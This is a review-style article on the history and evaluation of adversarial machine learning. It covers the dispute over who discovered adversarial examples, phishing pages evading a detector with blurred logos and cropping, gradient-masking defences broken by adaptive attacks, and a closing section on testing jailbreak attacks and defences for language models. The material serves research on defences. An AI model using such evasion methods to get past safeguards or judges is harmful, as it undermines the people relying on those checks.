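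Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, also calls it a misconception that changes have to be imperceptible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, which summarises a keynote lecture, explains that researchers use small changes because they can then assume that the original label still holds. Otherwise, they would have to ask people for the correct label of each altered image to score a classifier, which is slow and expensive. Goodfellow would prefer to test on every possible image if someone could supply the labels, and describes tests with small changes as tools for basic research and "not models of real-world security scenarios". Goodfellow and the Cagliari group largely agree on this point.

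### The case for rediscovery

The claim that deep-learning researchers rediscovered known results comes mainly from Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*. They first object to dating the field from 2014, because by then it already had ten years of published attacks, a taxonomy, evaluation methods and several proposed defences. It also had its own workshop on artificial intelligence and security, AISec, which reached its tenth edition in 2017.

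They also name techniques that deep-learning researchers rediscovered, including the surrogate classifier. Goodfellow describes how Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained their own model to imitate a target network's outputs, then used it to craft adversarial examples. The 2013 evasion paper had already used a surrogate in much the same way against PDF malware detectors. Biggio and Roli add that surrogates with a smoother decision function defeated distillation, a defence that hides a network's gradients, and they consider this essentially the same idea.

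The 2013 evasion attack and the 2014 attack on PDFrate both used an iterative gradient method with a projection step. Later researchers also introduced this procedure for deep networks as if it were new.

Biggio and Roli claim only a "parallel discovery" of the gradient attack by the two teams, which they say started from different premises. They use "re-discovering" only for surrogates, projected attacks and other ideas that followed, and say this happened independently.

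### The case for parallel discovery

Goodfellow gives much the same account from the other side of the debate. His slides for a guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), contain a short timeline. It starts in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues fooled neural networks, and then Szegedy and colleagues fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly". The last entry is Goodfellow's own work from 2014, an attack that takes less computation and needs only a single formula.

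In the 2018 paper, Goodfellow calls the two 2013 papers concurrent work and says the one by Biggio and colleagues came out first. The paper also mentions a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, the earliest written record of Szegedy's work that Goodfellow has.

The two methods are different enough to make independent discovery plausible. One team minimised the size of the change to the input, and the other minimised the classifier's score. They also used different optimisation methods for applications that had little in common. Both use the gradient of the classifier with respect to its input, which anyone who trains neural networks knows how to calculate.

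Goodfellow and Biggio disagree about who first showed transfer between classifiers. Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for the Cagliari team's 2013 evasion paper, whereas Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation. Both claims have some basis because the experiments differed. The evasion paper, which was published first, used a surrogate of the same type as the target and changed only the training data. Szegedy and colleagues showed a wider effect by also varying the network's layers and the type of classifier.

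### The case for a new phenomenon

Even if the method had precedents, the result may have been new. Nobody working on spam had reported that an accurate classifier could fail because of changes people cannot see. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" removes evidence the filter relies on, but the reader can see the misspelling. The altered 3s in the Cagliari digit test were also visibly different from the originals. In the ImageNet examples, everything a person uses to recognise the object is still there.

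The accuracy of the networks made the result more surprising. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, machine learning models usually made mistakes, so most researchers had little interest in how to cause more. Szegedy and colleagues presented the finding as a puzzle about networks that otherwise generalise well. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every point on a line. They said they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

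Their own results suggest a closer link to the older work. On MNIST, fooling a linear classifier with little regularisation took an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the 0.058 for the network with two hidden layers, so the weakness does not depend on depth. In the 2016 slides, Goodfellow attributes adversarial examples to "excessive linearity" and notes that modern deep networks are close to linear over large regions.

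In a linear classifier with many inputs, invisible changes can add up. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, each shift lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. A spam filter is vulnerable for the same reason, but a spammer has to change whole words, so they make a few large changes instead of many tiny ones.

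This explanation came after the discovery. Before 2013, researchers could have predicted this weakness in image classifiers from the theory of linear classifiers, but the older papers show no sign that anyone did. It is fair to credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering how small a change can fool an accurate deep network, but not with discovering that attackers can fool trained classifiers.

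### What the answer depends on

Much of the dispute comes from how adversarial examples are defined. Szegedy and colleagues defined them as correctly classified images changed imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies them. That excludes disguised spam and the visibly altered digits from Cagliari, so by this definition the 2013 paper comes first. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write that paper, now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, even if the attacker did not start from an existing image. His example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse an image classifier.

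Under the wider definition, adversarial examples include the spam messages of Dalvi and colleagues and the fake fingerprints that Matsumoto and colleagues used even earlier to deceive biometric systems. The person who coined the term therefore now uses a definition under which others produced adversarial examples first.

The exact date is not very important. Biggio and Roli base their timeline on peer-reviewed publications, whereas many researchers go by the first preprint. Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Banff, Canada, in April 2014.

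| Way of dating | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publication | September 2013 | April 2014 |
| First public version | September 2013 | December 2013 |
| Posted on the preprint server arXiv | August 2017 | December 2013 |

The Cagliari paper came first by seven months on one count and by three on another. The order reverses only if the papers are dated by their arXiv postings, because *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* was not posted there until nearly four years after the conference.

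A fourth way to date adversarial examples is by unpublished work, which may favour Szegedy. Biggio and Roli recall thinking of using the gradient while reading Šrndić and Laskov's 2013 paper on malicious PDF files, whereas Goodfellow's e-mail about Szegedy's work dates from 2012. However, the e-mail does not show how far that work had progressed, and Biggio and Roli may have read the PDF paper before it was published.

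Neither team seems to have known of the other's work. The Cagliari paper came out before Szegedy and colleagues posted their preprint. The preprint lists 13 references, none of them about spam filtering or security, and the nearest precedent it mentions is hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which researchers collect the examples a model gets wrong and train on them again. Szegedy and colleagues seem not to have known the security literature, which is consistent with independent discovery but also with Biggio and Roli's complaint that researchers in the two fields were not reading each other's work.

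That excuse is weaker for later papers, because by 2016 Goodfellow was showing students a timeline that began in 2004. Biggio and Roli's criticism of the starting date applies better to those papers than to the one by Szegedy and colleagues, who were not writing a history of attacks.

The remaining question is which of the later findings had precedents. It has a different answer for each.

| Idea in work on deep networks | Earlier work | What was different |
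|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the label | Dalvi and colleagues; Lowd and Meek | Words and linear filters |
| Attack that uses only the classifier's answers | Lowd and Meek | Linear filters |
| Surrogate classifiers | Biggio and colleagues | Surrogate of the same type as the target |
| Gradient steps with projection | Biggio and colleagues | SVMs and small networks |
| Training that allows for attacks | Dalvi and colleagues | Adjusted the probabilities of a naive Bayes filter |
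| Imperceptible changes to photographs | None that either side names | |

The first row weakens the claim that Szegedy and colleagues posed a new kind of problem. It also complicates Biggio and Roli's argument. They blame the search for minimal changes on the study of deep networks, but it was already present in the two spam papers that they count as the beginning of the field.

The parallel in training is also loose. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a digit network and reduced its test error to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with ordinary regularisation. They wanted better accuracy on normal images, whereas Dalvi and colleagues wanted a filter that would withstand spammers.

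### How credit is given now

Two conference awards have honoured the two groups, but neither settles the question. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its *Test of Time Award* (2022) to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for their 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines. Their attack uses gradients to find where an added training point does the most damage. The committee regarded the paper as one of the earliest and most influential on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The award therefore recognises the group's early work on attacks against training data rather than any work on adversarial examples.

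ICLR (2024) considered papers from its 2013 and 2014 conferences for its first Test of Time award. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Kingma and Welling won, and Szegedy and colleagues were the runner-up. ICLR credited Szegedy and colleagues with drawing attention to the vulnerability of neural networks and wrote that the idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks", which it described as attempts to fool a neural network. The claim is defensible because ICLR wrote "helped" and described the area in terms of neural networks. But ICLR mentioned concurrent work by another team in its citation for the winning paper and mentioned none in its citation for Szegedy and colleagues.

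Official guidance in the United States supports parallel discovery. NIST (2025) states that Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues "independently discovered" how to generate adversarial examples with gradients in 2013. It credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term and explains the difference between the two objectives. For earlier evasion attacks, it cites the spam papers and a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. (Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in training data, which most of this literature would call poisoning.)

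NIST still judges both attacks partly by how much they change the input. Its account says later methods improved on them by producing "even smaller perturbations", although Biggio and colleagues had never tried to make the changes small. It also says both attacks require full access to the model, without mentioning that Biggio and colleagues had attacked classifiers through a surrogate model.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) agree with Biggio and Roli on the starting date. They call a 2014 origin a "widespread misconception", name several recent surveys that appear to accept it, and begin their history with fake fingerprints and spam filters. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that deep learning is vulnerable. However, they credit projected gradient descent to Madry and colleagues, although the 2013 evasion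 attack already worked this way.

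## How well simulated attacks predict security in use

A simulated attack predicts how a classifier will perform in use only if real attackers do roughly what the designer assumed and the simulation finds the most damaging attack that those assumptions allow. Since 2017, researchers have found many evaluations that fail one condition or the other.

### Rules that real attackers do not follow

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised how researchers tested defences for deep networks. They found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, changes it by no more than a fixed distance ε, and wins if the network mislabels the result. Many of these papers presented such small changes as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a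 real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, but could not find a convincing example.

They group attackers by the inputs they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
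| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a particular content or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. Spammers usually have no reason to either, because they tend to write their messages from scratch.

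Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection from their criticism because it described attackers more realistically. They do object to two later papers that limited malware authors to changing a few of the detector's features, since real attackers can rewrite or encrypt most of a program as long as it still works. The objection also applies to the Android experiments on Sec-SVM, which measured attack strength by the number of changed features. Demontis and colleagues had already partly answered it by also testing apps that a commercial tool had disguised.

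Sometimes an attacker has an easier option that doesn't involve machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it, an attack several papers had warned about. They add that knocking it over works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

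An attacker may succeed by submitting unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered data. If a defence reduces accuracy from 95% to 87%, the chance of at least one error in ten independent attempts rises from 40% to 75%.

Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees with the others on this point in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommends choosing a classifier according to how often attackers are likely to be present, much like the break-even calculation for two spam filters with crossing curves. In one comparison of three image classifiers, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The third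 network, which also had a defence, was never the best choice.

### What attackers did to a phishing detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for direct evidence of how attackers behave. The idea came from a July 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, almost ten years after the meeting Roli and Laskov helped organise there. Participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

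The researchers searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial detector that recognises phishing web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and referred 9,174 of them to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

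The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the company's name out on 16. Many of these tricks interfere with character recognition, as image spam did in 2006. The pages therefore resemble the Cagliari group's 2007 simulation of obscured text more closely than its 2013 gradient attack.

The evidence does not establish the claim in the paper's title. Nobody can tell with certainty from a finished page whether an attacker used a gradient to make it, and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) admit in the slides for a talk on the paper that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A maximum-confidence attack tries to make the detector confident that a page is legitimate, so a successful one would probably never have reached the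 analysts. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

Similarly, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), gradient attacks remain impractical against network intrusion detection because outsiders cannot see the deployed model and the system is not built to answer their queries. But some security systems do reveal useful information. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes researchers discovering that Proofpoint, an email security company, was putting its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. An attacker could use such outputs to train a surrogate classifier.

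### The system around the classifier

A deployed classifier is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers that a spammer has to get past on Facebook:

1. The first layer checks whether a program, not a person, is carrying out the action.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
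4. The last examines the content itself, and contains the kind of deep network that researchers typically attack.

A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer of the defense caught it. The first layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many simulated black-box attacks depend on. Evaluating only the content classifier, which is the fourth layer, may therefore underestimate the security of the whole system.

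Simulations can also give a wrong estimate of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, competitors altered the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, to try to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past all seven, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries, the usual measure of effort, but took 42 days, while the person who came third took 12. These times exaggerate the difference in effort, since the winners deliberately waited to see what others would do. Still, the number of queries was clearly a poor guide to the time and expertise involved.

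Researchers have rarely measured these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images for their experiments, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 27% did not mention economics.

A phishing page that evades the detector must also deceive a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed phishing pages to 470 people. Three of the four kinds of adversarial page they made deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages. Participants noticed the fourth kind, which had added typing errors, significantly more often. They also recognised real evasive pages from Apruzzese's collection more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This partly supports Fumera and colleagues' 2006 argument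 that phishers cannot obscure much. The phishers of 2022 did obscure their logos, but this apparently made their pages less credible.

The simulated attacker's objective should therefore include the attack's effect on the victim. An objective that only rewards a low score g(x) will favour some attacks that no competent phisher would use.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the three who reported evasion were talking about errors in self-driving cars, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

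In one of the poisoning cases, the attackers were employees of a partner company who labeled the training data. They felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Designers seldom simulate attackers like these. The Cagliari framework can describe them, since it has the designer specify who can influence the training data, but a designer who thinks only of outsiders injecting samples would miss them.

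Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that attackers could not reach the data (11 replies), that evasion did not apply to their use of the model (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). These judgements may be too optimistic, because fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who did were more concerned about attacks.

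A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), compared the attackers in research papers with conditions in industry. It asked 271 practitioners about access to their models and data. Each of the six attacks it considered, including evasion and poisoning, was possible in some of the practitioners' systems. But researchers often assumed attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than the companies would allow.

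A complete security evaluation curve reduces this problem because the designer can ignore the results for unrealistically strong attacks. For example, in the Cagliari experiment on intrusion detection, the sudden drop at about 1% poisoning matters more than the results near 50%.

### What a worst-case test can promise

Defenders of simulated attacks can reply that the attacks had purposes other than predicting what attackers would do. The perfect-knowledge attacker was meant to give a lower limit on performance, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept such attackers as appropriate in research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that robustness can also measure scientific progress, so some tests don't involve forecasting at all.

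This is a good reply to the complaint that real attackers know less than simulated ones, but it fails when real attackers make changes that the simulation didn't allow. Blurring a logo can alter many pixels by a large amount, so a test restricted to small changes doesn't show whether the detector can withstand blurring, even if the simulated attacker knew every detail of the detector.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits. The training protected it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues let their attacker change background pixels by any amount, but not the digit. A person could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. They also drew a line across the image in a random direction, which required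 no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts needed to cause an error was six.

An upper limit on the damage can also be correct but too loose to help the designer decide what to do, as was the limit that came from assuming silicone fingerprints were perfect copies.

Apruzzese and colleagues therefore propose adding costs to the proactive cycle. The designer first compares the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack to judge how likely the attack is. The designer then simulates the attack to find how much damage it would do, and builds a countermeasure only if it costs less than the risk it removes. For example, if an attack would cause $50,000 of damage and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, so a defence that costs $5,000 a year isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $10,000 a year and the defence is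 worthwhile.

The likelihood is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), who tried to follow Biggio and Roli's advice for phishing detectors, note that estimating it requires a detailed analysis of each threat and of the resources attackers are willing to invest. The Barth result on reactive defence suggests that defenders could get this information by recording the attacks that occur and revising their estimates.

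### Weak attacks that made defences look strong

Even if the designer describes the attacker correctly, the test gives a true lower limit on the classifier's performance under attack only if the simulation finds the worst attack. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it for a nonlinear classifier. The early belief that nonlinear classifiers resist evasion was based partly on tests that used an attack too simple for them.

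Researchers repeated this error on a larger scale with deep networks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke more defences. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences across these two papers and another by Carlini and Wagner, all of them less robust than their designers had reported.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, these defences had made adversarial examples harder for standard programs to find, but had not removed them. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the slope of the score is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent then has no direction to follow and returns the original image, so the measured accuracy is as high under attack as without one. An attacker who knows about the rounding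 can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then check whether the altered image still fools the complete system.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, but uses a fixed attack unchanged against every classifier. The 2014 framework paper contains both kinds. The attack in its spam experiment was adaptive, because the attacker ranked words by each filter's own weights. The attack in its intrusion experiment was fixed, because the attacker copied the same malicious packets whichever setting the detector used. The spam results are therefore a safer basis for comparing classifiers.

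Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking for "hardness inversion", where a classifier appears to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker with perfect knowledge can copy what a less informed one would do, so if accuracy is 60% under a perfect-knowledge attack and 45% under an attack built using a surrogate model, the first attack must have missed changes that would have fooled the classifier. Passing this check doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because both attacks may be weak. Finding the worst small change to an input is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

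### Checking the attack as well as the classifier

The Cagliari group and its partners later looked for ways to detect failed attacks automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) sorts failures by how they affect the search for an adversarial example. It identifies two previously undescribed failures that affected many popular attack programs and past evaluations. It also proposes six indicators that warn the tester of a failure, with a procedure for correcting each failure, and tests them on more than 15 models in three application areas.

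The one-feature toy classifier that illustrated the 2013 attack shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose a program starts at x = 1 and always moves 2 units downhill. Its first step takes it to 3, where the score is −0.90 and the attack succeeds. The slope there is almost zero but still slightly negative, so the next step takes it to 5, where the score is 0.08 and the classifier detects the sample. It then alternates between 3 and 5. If the program takes ten steps and returns only the last point, it ends at 5 and reports that the attack failed, although it found a successful sample five times. The tester can correct this by keeping the best point found or using smaller steps.

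The choice of attack program matters too. Researchers tend to report that their new attack beats earlier ones, but they run their experiments under different conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, 2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations. Few attacks were clearly better than the rest, and faults in the code made many of them less effective.

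A designer who tests a classifier with only one published attack program may be using a faulty one. Running several attacks and recording the worst result for each input reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because all the programs may fail against the same defence.

### Harder evaluations for language models

Large language models, which power chatbots, have made both problems more difficult. In *Position*, published at ICML in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problems studied in attacking and defending these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than before. Carlini, who had broken many of the earlier defences, is a co-author.

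The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. A spam filter either blocks an email or delivers it, but no formula decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. Some count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence can also get a misleadingly good score if it filters answers with a model similar to the judge, because it blocks nearly everything the judge would count as a successful attack, while harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise still get through.

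Attacks are also harder to optimise, because text changes in whole units instead of by small amounts. Researchers also seldom limit what the attacker may write. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automated programs at getting past the models' safeguards, but they rely on a comparison from 2024, so this may no longer be true.

Rando and colleagues find that the first evaluations of several language-model defences overestimated their robustness, as later tests showed. Carlini and others had already found this problem with image classifiers. Designers often train a model against known attacks, so a fixed collection of those attacks is a weak test of how it will handle new ones. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same version.

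Rando and colleagues discuss the counterargument that the field has finally started working on real security problems, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018. When research on language models dropped the artificial restriction to small changes, it also lost the clear measurements that the restriction had made possible. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that they choose narrow, well-defined problems in the second case.

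Another counterargument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but reply that it shows progress against average attacks, while most models still fail under the worst ones. Companies can make failures less likely by adding safeguards around a model, much as Facebook does with its layers. But if outsiders cannot examine those safeguards, their apparent strength may depend on obscurity.

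### What carries over from the 2014 procedure

The Cagliari framework was designed for classifiers that use a fixed list of features and score each input, where every input has a correct label. A designer testing a language model can keep parts of the procedure but has to replace others.

| Part of the procedure | Use with a language model |
|---|---|
| Describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability | Still works, but someone has to judge whether the attacker reached the goal |
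| Setting the share of inputs that attackers manipulate | Still works |
| Measuring performance at increasing attack strength | Works with a new unit of strength |
| Calculating the best attack | No exact method, so testers have to search |
| Testing on data held back from training | Difficult, because the training data cover much of the internet and companies rarely publish them |
| Retraining to measure the effect of poisoning | Often unaffordable, because one training run can cost millions of dollars |

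The second row matters for any system whose users are mostly honest. A language model that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful answers but be useless, so the designer also has to measure how well it serves ordinary users. The 2014 data model separates attackers from ordinary users and lets the designer vary the share of attackers.

Attack strength is harder to transfer. The number of changed words is a sensible measure when the attacker starts from a particular spam email, but someone attacking a chatbot has no original message to change. A designer could plot the share of successful attacks against the number of attempts or the hours that skilled testers spend. Attempts are easier to count, but the phishing contest showed how misleading that count can be.
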